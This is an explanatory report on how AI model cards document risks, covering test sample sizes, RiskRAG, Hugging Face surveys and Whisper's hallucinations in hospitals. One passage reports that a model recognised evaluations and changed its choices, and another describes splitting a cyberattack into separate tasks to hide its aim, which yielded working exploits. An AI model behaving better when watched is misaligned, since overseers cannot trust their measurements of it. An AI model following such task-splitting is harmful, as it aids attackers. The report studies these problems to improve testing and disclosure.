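At 0.75%, the pharmacy chain would still give out 75 unsafe answers a month. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 questions with no failures. It could write:

> We found no unsafe answers in a test of 400 questions about medicines. A test of this size could miss a problem that affects up to about 0.75% of answers. We asked the questions in English, one at a time, with no system prompt or filter, and a pharmacist judged the answers. We have not tested other languages or longer conversations. If a wrong dose could reach a patient, we recommend having a pharmacist or doctor check the answers and testing the model on questions from your own users.

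The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test. OpenAI added a caveat about this to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". For example, Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of Fable 5.1, the firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. If each prompt had been an independent test, that would put the limit below 0.05%. In another set of tests, which gave the model separate tasks without revealing the overall aim, 4 of 10 sessions ended with a working exploit, a rate nobody could have predicted from the first result. A second, weaker model supplied the crucial steps in each of those four sessions, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable's help.

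### Why test prompts may not represent real traffic

The interval in the worked example accounts for chance in which questions the company wrote, but not for differences between those questions and the ones real users ask. Those differences could easily be the larger source of error.

Many safety tests contain only harmful requests, whereas most users never make one. Fable 5.1's 5.33% is a share of harmful requests, not of all answers, so a warning should say "5% of harmful requests" rather than just "5%". If one request in 1,000 on some service were harmful (an invented figure), a million requests would include 1,000 harmful ones and produce about 53 harmful answers. The number could be higher, because people who want a harmful answer may try again when the model refuses, and a test that sends each request once doesn't measure that.

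Test prompts are often less varied than their number suggests. For its new test of influence operations, Anthropic wrote 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each, for a total of 160. If the model mishandles one scenario, it may well fail all ten conversations based on it, so an interval that treats the 160 conversations as independent tests would be too narrow. The medicine company would have the same problem if its 400 questions were 40 questions reworded ten times each, and its card should then give both 400 and 40.

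In Anthropic's longer tests, a Claude model also plays the user, following instructions from policy experts. This lets the company run many conversations cheaply and repeat them for each new model. But a simulated user may be more patient, articulate or predictable than a person in distress. Tests also often differ from real use in language. Cohere handles this well by stating that its models support 23 languages and that it evaluated 13 of them less rigorously, so readers working in those 13 know to run a test before relying on the card.

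The tested version may differ slightly from the one people use. xAI tested a near-final version of Grok 4 Fast, and Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with a near-final version of its system prompt. These differences are often harmless, and developers can disclose them in one sentence.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, found evidence that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. If models behave better when they think someone is testing them, measured rates of harm will be too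 low, and using more prompts would not correct that.

The best way to test a product that is already running is to use a sample of real requests, with users' permission and personal details removed. A developer releasing an open model usually has no such sample, but it can describe its test prompts well enough for downstream developers to judge how closely those prompts resemble their own traffic, and ask them to repeat the test with prompts of their own.

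### Finding risks to test with RiskRAG

Developers can only measure the failures they think to look for. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests risks by searching what people have already written about similar models. It is named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model writes from them. To decide what a risk report should contain, Rao's team reviewed eight papers and held design sessions with 16 AI developers, all of whom had downloaded or uploaded a model on GitHub or Hugging Face in the previous six months.

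The tool takes a description of the new model and finds the model cards and incident reports closest to it in meaning. It searches 2,672 Hugging Face model cards with distinct risk sections and 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm that AI systems have caused. Only a minority of model cards on Hugging Face discuss risks. The language model GPT-4o then rewrites the risks from the matching cards and incidents in a fixed format of verb, object and explanation, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions."

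Another program generates likely uses of the model, and RiskRAG matches the risks to four of them. It also looks for remedies in the same cards and attaches them to the risks. For the example above, it recommends filtering out irrelevant or inappropriate suggestions. Finally, it ranks the risks, giving priority to those that affect more of the four uses or have already caused harm in a recorded incident.

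The format requires the writer to name an action and its effect, which is better than "may be biased". But it has no place for how often the model fails, which test showed it, or under what conditions. For the language model DistilBERT, RiskRAG produced "Underperforms on non-English languages", a reasonable guess based on similar models. The developer has to find out which languages and task are affected, and how badly, to turn that guess into a warning.

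Rao and colleagues checked the tool against the risk sections of popular cards. In the setting they chose, it found 75% of the risks listed on the cards, but only 20% of the risks it suggested matched anything on the card. They argue that the cards were incomplete, and they judged most of the suggestions for the ten most downloaded models relevant. That is plausible, but they judged relevance by reading the suggestions and did not test the models. A developer who pasted in the whole list would probably warn about some faults the model doesn't have.

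They then ran two studies with users. In one, 50 developers read a RiskRAG report and the risk sections of an ordinary model card, each about a different model, and wrote emails asking a manager to approve the models for use in hiring. The RiskRAG report was preferred by 74% of the developers. On a five-point scale, they rated it higher for the range of risks it covered (4.46 against 3.40) and for giving clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08). They also rated it slightly higher for ease of understanding and relevance to the task, but those differences could have been due to chance. All 50 were men under 40 living in the United States.

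In the other study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for captioning photographs or transcribing speech. The RiskRAG report was the favourite of 58% of the developers, 63% of the designers and 70% of the media professionals. Three of the researchers judged that developers and designers explained their choices better after reading it. The improvement for media professionals was too small to rule out chance.

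Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choice after reading about the risks. Rao and colleagues interpret this as more careful thinking. They report a larger drop with RiskRAG than with the ordinary card, but the difference was not statistically significant. The RiskRAG reports also had a coloured chart, which many participants praised, so the studies can't show how much of the benefit came from the wording of the risks and how much from the layout.

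RiskRAG seems most useful before testing begins. A developer can take its list of risks, cross out what doesn't apply, and design a test for each of the most serious risks that remain. Any risk the developer doesn't have time to test can go in the card as untested, with a note that it comes from similar models.

### How much detail to publish

A warning that is specific enough to help a downstream developer might also help someone who wants harmful output. The risk depends on whether anyone would seek out that output. Nobody wants the wrong dose for their child, so a medicine company can describe a dosing fault exactly without this risk. The same goes for most errors, stereotypes and unprompted insults, which harm people who weren't looking for them.

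Some people do want help with weapons, fraud or hacking, and parts of a warning could help them get it. The subject and the rate of harmful answers might help them choose a model and decide whether to ask again, but they could learn as much by sending a few dozen requests. The exact prompts that worked and the answers they produced would save them real effort. A developer choosing a filter mostly needs the subject, the rate, the setting and the remedy, and can do without the prompts.

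Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to requests made to seem legitimate. It describes in general terms how these requests were presented, but includes no working prompt. This is enough for downstream developers to know to include such requests in their own tests, and it reveals little to misusers that isn't already common knowledge.

If a model card leaves out the prompts, readers can't repeat the test or check that the grading was fair. Developers can partly make up for this by sharing the prompts privately with outside testers and publishing what those testers find. They should also state in the card that something is missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the most serious dangers from its models, is public only in redacted form, but it includes a section on the scope of the redactions.

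There is less reason to withhold detail from a model card when the model is open, even though its developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can test it as often as they like with nobody watching, so a vague card does little to slow a misuser down. Downstream developers have no filters except the ones they add, so they need the detail more than customers of a hosted model do. The company behind a hosted model can also wait until it has fixed a serious weakness before describing it.

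A developer can use concern about misuse as an excuse to leave out an embarrassing result. To guard against this, the developer can ask whether the omitted detail would help someone get a harmful answer. A failure rate of 5.33%, or the fact that it has risen since the last model, would hardly help.

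## Why many warnings are copied, vague or missing

Most model cards on Hugging Face have no section on risks, and most of the risk sections that exist are blank. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all the cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They used GPT-4o to extract the risks each section described, and compared its answers with their own reading of a sample.

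| | Cards | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a risk section | 64,116 | 13.9% |
| With a risk section that describes a risk | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Left after removing exact copies | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85% of the risk sections had no substantive content. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the template's default instruction to describe the risks unchanged. Most of the other sections without substantive content only referred readers to another card.

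Rao and colleagues also report that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. This figure exaggerates how much developers copy, because most of the duplicates are blank templates. Among the 9,668 cards that described a risk, about 70% repeated another card's section.

Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt a model often reuse the base model's risk section. For a compressed version of a model, most of the original warnings probably still hold, and a copied warning is more useful than none. But further training can make a copied warning badly wrong. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content. Copying the parent's warning into the new card would have greatly understated that risk.

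### The change since 2022

Rao and colleagues repeated their analysis on an October 2022 snapshot that Liang and colleagues had collected for an earlier study of 32,111 cards. They concluded that the share of cards with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14%.

That fall may not be real, because Rao and colleagues give two different counts of cards with risk sections in 2022. They report 5,546 (17.3%) in their methods and 4,546 (14.2%) in their results. The lower count matches their breakdown of 367 cards with no risk information and 4,179 with some. If the lower count is right, the share hardly changed.

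Either count shows a much larger change. The share of all cards that described a risk fell from at least 13% in 2022 to 2.1% in 2024. The number of such cards more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew 14-fold. Counting headings would miss this decline because nearly all the additional risk sections were empty.

### What the warnings leave out

GPT-4o found 37,401 mentions of risks in the 9,668 cards. Rao and colleagues identified 2,863 distinct risks in the unique cards. Some are precise enough to act on. One developer warns that a model has trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens, and another that a model has trouble recognising the emotion "fear". Others are so general that they could appear on any card, such as the warnings that a model "makes mistakes" or "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly".

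Rao and colleagues compared the 37,401 mentions with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database to see whether developers warn about the harms that happen. GPT-4o sorted both into the same seven categories.

| Type of harm | Share of mentions in cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Model errors and failures | 37% | 24% |
| False information | 10% | 13% |
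| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | Under 1% | 2% |

The gap is widest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one, scammers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning Rao and colleagues quote from a card is that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". A company building a video app could read that as a selling point. A more useful warning would be that people could use the model to impersonate someone, with advice to label the videos or block requests to depict real people.

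The two columns count different things, so developers shouldn't try to make them match. The database relies on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a scam than a slow loss of skills at work. The figures for cards include copies, so one widely reused paragraph can count thousands of times. Still, a gap of 4% to 22% is large, plausibly because a developer can see a model's errors during ordinary testing but has to imagine what a stranger might do with it. One developer told Tang and colleagues that predicting misuse of an open model was "a speculative guess", and that the company's lawyers had thought of cases the developer hadn't.

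### Why other surveys find more warnings

Smaller surveys make model cards look better. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, analysed 100 cards from Hugging Face. About 65% had something on safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias and out-of-scope uses, while more than 90% described the model's architecture. The researchers don't explain how they chose the cards. They also counted a topic as present even if the developer only touched on it, which they judged was often the case for safety and bias.

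They also found 947 different section names across the cards, including 97 for information about usage. A reader comparing several models may therefore have to look through each card to find the warnings. A search for standard headings, such as the one that produced the 14% figure, will also miss some warnings.

In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 18 cards for popular models, defined as the top 10% by downloads or by likes. A keyword search found text about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. With so few cards, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 44% to 84%. The sampled cards were also unusually long, with a median of about 1,040 words, against 450 to 480 for popular models generally. Wu and colleagues didn't judge the quality of the warnings or run the same search on cards for less popular models, so their result doesn't show whether popular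 models have better warnings.

These results can all be true because the count of 461,181 cards includes abandoned experiments and models that almost nobody uses, while the smaller samples probably contain more models whose developers expected others to use them. People choosing a popular model will often find some kind of warning, though most models probably don't have one.

A further survey, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), seems to show far worse gaps in documentation. The researchers used a tool from the software security group OWASP to generate AI bills of materials, which are software-readable files that list a model's components and documentation. They did this for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool recorded limitations for 16.7% of the models, a safety risk assessment for 9.8%, and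 intended use and ethical considerations for none.

The zero almost certainly means that the tool failed to pick up information about intended use. Intended use is a standard heading, and Wu and colleagues describe such a section on a well-known card. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Their percentages measure what one program could extract, which matters to a company that screens models automatically, but they shouldn't be quoted as the share of cards with warnings.

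Comparisons between groups of models in this study are more useful because the same tool processed all of them. It found limitations for 49% of models with citations for both a research paper and a dataset, but only 7% of models with neither. Developers who document their work in other ways seem more likely to write about its limits, although the tool may also detect limitations more easily in a well-organised card.

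Developers with more resources have gaps too. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to score public documents, including system cards and blog posts, about 50 open and closed models. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of 200 possible points (4 per model) for what their developers disclosed about deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 of 200 for child safety. Some large laboratories, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80% overall, while most providers scored below 60%.

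### Why developers write them this way

Surveys of cards can't show what the developers were thinking. Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. The interviewees included company staff, academics and hobbyists, and most had fine-tuned existing models.

Several developers thought the most important risks were too hard to measure. One called toxicity and bias "way too hard" to document and compared them to sarcasm, which varies between cultures. Given a choice, this developer would test whatever was easiest to measure. Another tested for bias by gender, race and age because the test was easy to add and other developers used it. The same person reported nothing about hallucinations, having rarely seen companies test for them.

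Tang and colleagues reply that researchers have measured toxicity and bias across cultures, so these developers based their decision on how hard the work seemed. They also say that when reasonable people would rate an answer differently, a tester can record every defensible rating instead of choosing one. A developer could then report that 2% of answers were toxic under a narrow definition and 6% under a broad one (invented figures), which is far more useful than leaving toxicity out.

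The developers also got little response from readers. One academic team wrote at length about ethical considerations but never got feedback on its section about bias and limitations. Another developer, whose team had red-teamed its model, found that people called the section good but unnecessary. A lack of feedback is weak evidence that nobody used the warnings, since a reader who avoids a problem has no reason to write in. But it makes the work hard to justify when the same hours could go into improving the model.

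Commercial pressure also encourages vague warnings. A developer at a start-up selling efficient models believed it was possible to measure hallucinations and bias, but the company had put efficiency first. Another developer asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". A vague warning lets such a developer acknowledge problems without giving competitors a figure to quote.

Several developers doubted that writing the warning was their job. One who fine-tuned models saw no need to report bias from a published dataset and thought somebody else was probably checking it. Others left testing to whoever deployed the model. Both positions are partly reasonable. The original developer can't foresee every use, and the deployer may know little about how the model was trained. But the warning won't get written if each leaves it to the other.

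Worry about blame can lead teams to copy warnings. One team pasted the same disclaimer into every card it published so that people would know it wasn't liable. "We just provide the files", the developer said. A team with that aim has little reason to describe a particular fault, because general wording can cover every model and every complaint.

The better warnings came from developers who had help. In one company, an ethics team wrote the risk section after trying to make the model produce offensive content; the developers wrote the rest of the card themselves. Tang and colleagues reproduce an anonymised card from a project with similar support. Its developers gave the model photographs of people and asked it to write a résumé, a dating profile and an account of a recent arrest for each, then compared the results by gender and race. They also warn that the model will offer a medical diagnosis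 if asked. On another anonymised card, the developers warn that the model may produce stereotypes, errors and "irrelevant or repetitive outputs", but none of these warnings is based on a test.

Organisations that can afford an ethics team also have more money for testing, so the interviews can't show how much the team contributed. One committed person may be enough to cover some subjects. For example, one academic group reported its model's environmental effects systematically because it had someone dedicated to climate impact.

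All 17 developers lived in the United States or the European Union, and because they had volunteered to talk about documentation, they probably cared about it more than most developers do. Their accounts explain vague and copied warnings well, but they explain less about the 52,983 blank templates, many of which may belong to people who uploaded an experiment and never expected anyone else to use it.

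### Automatic card writing

A language model can fill a blank card in minutes. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested two tools on 48 models with long, popular cards. MCTidy rearranges an existing card under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. MCGenie writes a new card from the model's other files and, if there is one, its research paper.

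MCTidy largely solves the problem of model cards using 97 different names for the same section. The new cards it produced kept a median of 93.8% of the information in the old ones, and only 1.9% of their sections contained something that belonged elsewhere. But the worst one kept less than half, so a developer still has to compare the new card with the old one.

The tool also added text that the original card didn't support in about 10% of the sections, most often under intended users and ethical considerations (15 of the 48 cards each). Under intended users, it tended to add groups the developer hadn't named, such as businesses and educators. In 10 cards, it copied the template's own instructions into the ethics section, much like the blank templates on Hugging Face. For one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that weren't in the original.

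Some of these additions are worse than leaving the section blank. A school that finds "educators" among the intended users could reasonably assume that the developer had schools in mind, and an invented safety practice could persuade a company to skip a test of its own. Toma and colleagues consider most of the additions vague, low-risk and easy to correct, which may be true of a stray line of template text.

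MCGenie starts with less information. Its instructions require it to cite a file for every statement and to write "Insufficient information" where the files don't cover a subject. A panel of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards, and between one and three faulty sections in each of the others. The panel checked only whether the files supported each statement. If a paper claims that a model rarely produces toxic text, MCGenie can repeat the claim and the panel will mark it correct, even if the model often produces such text in use.

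The tool had trouble finding some information, including warnings. It left the caveats section empty in 12 of the 48 cards and recommendations empty in 11, while people had left each empty in 3. Its main source was the model's research paper. When Toma and colleagues withheld the paper for the 26 models that had one, the tool left recommendations empty in 20 cards and out-of-scope uses in 19. Most open models have no paper. The tool in the bill-of-materials study found a reference to a paper for only 13.5% of the models.

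A program cannot extract results from a test that nobody ran, so it should often leave a section empty. If developers prefer a tool that always writes something, readers may take a fluent paragraph about bias as evidence that somebody examined the model, whereas they would easily recognise a blank template. Automatic writing is best for the technical sections and for putting existing warnings where readers expect them. The developer should write any new warning from test results, and check every generated sentence about users, ethics and safety against its source.

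### How to recognise a boilerplate warning

A reviewer can check a warning in a few minutes without running the model:

1. **Replace the model's name with another model's.** If the sentence is just as true, it is boilerplate.
2. **Search for the exact wording.** If it comes from the base model's card, find out whether anyone has tested the new model since.
3. **Ask what result would prove the warning wrong.** No test can contradict "may sometimes make errors".
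4. **Look for the evidence.** The card should include a test result, an example or at least a reason to expect the fault.
5. **Ask what the reader should do differently.** A useful warning gives someone a reason to add a filter, run a test or choose another model.
6. **Look for deliberate misuse.** If the card covers only accidents and errors, the developer may not have considered what a fraudster could do with the model.
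7. **Look for lists with no clear end.** After "risks including bias", a reader can't tell whether the developer found one problem or ten.

The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, has a strict example of the last check. CRFM runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards developers a point for each item they disclose in enough detail. Anthropic had disclosed that it cleaned its training data with several methods, "including deduplication and classification". CRFM gave no point, partly because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. The word causes the same doubt in a warning.

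Two warnings from the studies above show how the checks work. One developer wrote that a model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". This is true of every language model, no test could disprove it, and it gives the reader nothing to act on. The warning that a model will offer a medical diagnosis on request is much better because some models refuse such requests, anyone can check the claim with a single question, and a company building a health app knows it needs to block or review those answers.

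### When a general warning is honest

A warning can fail most of these checks and still be the best its author can offer. A developer who hasn't measured how often a model fails can't truthfully give a rate, and a made-up detail would do more harm than a vague sentence. One academic developer told Tang and colleagues that without a systematic evaluation, the team could only warn that models like theirs were prone to hallucination and that users shouldn't rely on them. This warning was accurate, and without it readers might have thought the model had no such problem, since newcomers may not know that language models invent facts.

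This defence works only if readers can tell that nobody ran a test. "May produce harmful content" looks the same whether the developer ran 10,000 tests or none. A small developer could write this instead:

> We have not tested this model for false or harmful output. Other language models produce both, so we expect this one to do so too. We fine-tuned it from a model whose card lists known problems, and we have not checked which of them remain. We recommend testing it on your own prompts before using it in a product.

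Nearly all of this warning could appear on thousands of other model cards, but readers would know not to mistake it for a finding. The lack of safety testing is harder to excuse when a company had the staff to measure speed and efficiency and chose not to measure anything else. If such a company publishes the same warning, a customer can fairly ask why it didn't run safety tests.

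## Whether readers see warnings and act on them

Even a specific, tested warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Suppose a developer discloses in a model card that a speech recogniser sometimes writes sentences nobody said. The person at risk may be a patient whose doctor uses a note-taking app, and neither of them will open the card. The app's maker might have read it, or might have taken the model from a cloud catalogue whose description left the warning out.

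The drafter can do something at each step:

| Step | How the warning gets lost | What the drafter can do |
|---|---|---|
| A downstream developer chooses a model | The developer reads the opening lines and copies the sample code | Put the most serious warning in the summary, above the code |
| The developer downloads the model, perhaps from another company's site | The other company writes its own description | Write a version of two or three sentences for other sites to copy, and show it beside the download link |
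| People use the finished product | They never see the card | Draft a notice for users and recommend where in the product to show it |

### Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI released the speech recogniser Whisper in 2022, and anyone can download it. In July 2024 the model card for its large-v3 version, titled *Whisper*, had two warnings that mattered for hospitals. OpenAI recommended against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", and warned that transcripts may include text "not actually spoken in the audio input", which it called hallucination.

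Both warnings are accurate, but a busy developer could easily miss them because they come after more than a dozen blocks of sample code. The advice on high-risk uses is under "Evaluated Use", a subheading of "Fine-Tuning", a section that a developer with no plans to train the model would probably skip. The warning about invented text is further down, with no example and no figure for how often it happens.

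The card also never mentions medicine, so a company selling medical transcription could argue that the warning about high-risk uses didn't apply because its product only writes notes and the doctor makes the decisions. And because OpenAI didn't connect the two warnings, someone who read only the advice on high-risk uses might think the danger was misheard words. A doctor would often notice those but might miss an invented sentence, which can read perfectly well.

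Medical centres used Whisper despite the warnings. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press article from October 2024, reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but Nabla erased the recordings for what it called "data safety reasons", so clinicians could check a doubtful sentence only against memory.

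According to Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter on health care security, Nabla, the downstream developer, says it knew Whisper's limitations and therefore spent several years and millions of dollars building a set of 7,000 hours of medical recordings to improve the model. Deciding that it could fix the fault may have been reasonable, but Nabla made that decision alone unless it also told clinics and patients about the fault. The one patient form that AP describes, from a California health network, asked for permission to share the audio with vendors.

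### How often Whisper invented text

The best-known measurement of Whisper's hallucination rate comes from *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke of Cornell University, Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia and their colleagues. They ran Whisper on more than 13,000 short clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection that includes recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. AP reports 187 hallucinations, or about 1.4% of the clips. Later papers, such as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), round the rate to 1%.

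Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the passages Whisper invented to be harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority. These harmful passages appeared in roughly one clip in 200. In one clip, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". In another, it made up a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

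Hallucinated text was more common in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity, according to the summary in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). People with aphasia often pause to find a word, so the fault probably affects them more than most speakers, a difference that an average rate of 1% would not show.

The rate is also per clip. A medical visit is as long as many clips, so the share of visits with at least one invention could be much higher if Whisper ran unmodified. This may explain some of the high figures AP collected from individual developers. One researcher found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings, but a long transcript counts even if it contains only one invented phrase.

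### What has happened since

Nabla responded by testing its own model on the study's 187 problem clips. It reports that reviewers compared each transcript with the correct one, in three passes, and found no invented text. This is good evidence that its model doesn't share those failures, but much weaker evidence about new ones, because Nabla tested only clips on which a different model had failed. Even if the clips were a fair sample of medical speech, zero failures in 187 clips would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.6%, higher than the rate in the original study. Nabla now says it has over 45,000 clinician users.

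Whisper still invents text, most obviously when nobody is speaking and the correct transcript is blank. Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% on a different set of sounds in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. The method in *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced invented text on clips without speech by over 80%. A clinic benefits from this research only if its vendor builds a fix into the product.

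Whisper also remains in wide use. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out that developers have trained newer models, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults can spread to them, though they don't always. *Calm-Whisper* cites *Careless Whisper* as noting that Distil-Whisper is less prone to inventing text on long recordings. Whoever writes the card for such a model has to test for this fault again.

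Other companies that offer Whisper vary widely in how they pass on OpenAI's warnings. DeepInfra's *whisper tiny*, a page for the smallest version, repeats the advice on high-risk uses word for word. NVIDIA describes large-v3 as "ready for commercial use", adds a general disclaimer that AI output may be inaccurate or offensive, and links to OpenAI's card. Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large*, a catalogue page last updated six months after AP's report, has a summary written by ChatGPT. OpenAI recommends against high-risk uses, but the summary advises using the model "with caution" in those cases. It mentions that the model can repeat text but not that it can invent text. It does tell readers to review the original card.

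If the drafter doesn't write a short version of the card, someone else will, perhaps with a language model. With the study's results, a drafter could give other sites this:

> Whisper sometimes adds sentences that nobody said. In a study of short clips it did so about 1% of the time, and more often in recordings with long pauses. Some of the invented text was violent, and in one case it named a medicine that does not exist. Do not use Whisper for medical records unless someone checks the transcript against the recording, and keep the recording until they have.

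### Fuller cards and downloads

It is hard to tell whether a card changes what developers do, because most of them read or skip it in private. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, measured one visible result, downloads. They chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

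The researchers uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next week. They compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change. Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models.

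Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier group. That explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads. With so few models, a handful of them could also account for much of the large rise in the later group.

Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people used the models more safely. A detailed card can attract users by making a model easier to understand and try, whatever warnings it includes. A good warning might reduce downloads by turning away people whose plans the model doesn't suit. To measure the effect of warnings, researchers would need to compare what people build after reading the same card with and without its limitations section.

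*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports a study in which practitioners compared the original documentation of a general, a medical and a creative language model with versions reorganised into a fixed hierarchy. For all three models, participants favoured the reorganised version, both for understanding the task quickly and as the one they would consult. In 15 of 23 answers about how much detail the cards should have, they favoured a high level (65%, 95% interval 45% to 81%). The researchers call the study a pilot and don't treat it as evidence that people would work better with the reorganised versions. People who say they want detail may still skip it when they have a deadline.

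### Telling users how a model fails

The evidence about warnings inside a product is better. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment with 225 online workers in the United States. Each person labelled 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite photographs or identifying birds. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI's suggested answer and a statement that the AI was 90% accurate. A third group saw all of this plus a warning on the 10 items of a type the AI often got wrong, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

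The researchers set the AI's answers in advance. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 items with warnings.

| Task | People with AI and warnings, compared with people working alone | Compared with people who had the AI but no warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | More accurate, by 6 to 22 percentage points | No significant difference |
| Satellite photographs | No significant difference | No significant difference |
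| Birds | More accurate, by up to 16 points | No significant difference overall |

The last column shows the effect of the warnings alone. It gives no clear evidence that they raised overall accuracy, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The results for one pair of woodpeckers are more encouraging. People who saw the AI's wrong suggestions without a warning identified these birds less accurately than people with no AI, but a warning brought accuracy back up. The participants could already tell the woodpeckers apart, and the warning gave them a reason to trust their own judgment.

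Warnings didn't measurably help people judge the fake reviews that carried them. Cabrera and colleagues think this is because people who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. A warning is most useful to someone who has another way to find the right answer. A clinician checking a transcript could use the recording, which is a strong reason to keep it. Since Whisper tends to invent text during pauses, a transcription app could highlight any text it wrote over a long silence and let the clinician replay those seconds. A line at the bottom of every note saying that AI can make mistakes wouldn't show the clinician which passages to check.

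The warnings don't seem to have put people off in this experiment, as those who saw them rated the AI about as helpful and trustworthy as those who didn't. Real users may react differently, since these workers had nothing at stake in the AI's mistakes and labelled only 30 items each. Cabrera and colleagues also caution that people start to ignore messages that appear constantly, so they advise keeping warnings for common or serious failures.

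### Expert readers

Some people would object that this expects too much of ordinary readers. They would argue that most people learn what a card says from a few experts, such as researchers, journalists and procurement staff, who read it closely.

A safety team choosing a classifier can act on an error rate published in a model card. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model cards paper, co-wrote it. The paper argues that online platforms had relied on a few such tools with almost no published evidence of how well they worked, and that the test results in this card let platforms use the classifier more effectively.

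Researchers can also check a developer's statements. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes turning safety claims in system cards into tests. This works badly for a disclosure that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", because a model that complies only confirms the disclosure. Other experts compare documents, as a centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula did in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Others publicise a single passage, as Willison (2026) did in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* with one about hidden safeguards that a reader had found.

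To reach a wider public, the newsletter Free Systems turned model cards into Pokémon-style trading cards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) explain in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that they did this because the originals are so hard to compare. Laboratories often test different things, and even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. The collection covers 28 models from nine developers, and its creators invite visitors to compare the models, assess the safety evidence and find gaps in the reporting.

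The trading cards will probably reach people who would never open a system card, but warnings can become less prominent in them. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra opens with a capability score of 99 and results in games and mathematics, so someone who glances at it will learn how strong the model is before learning anything about how it fails.

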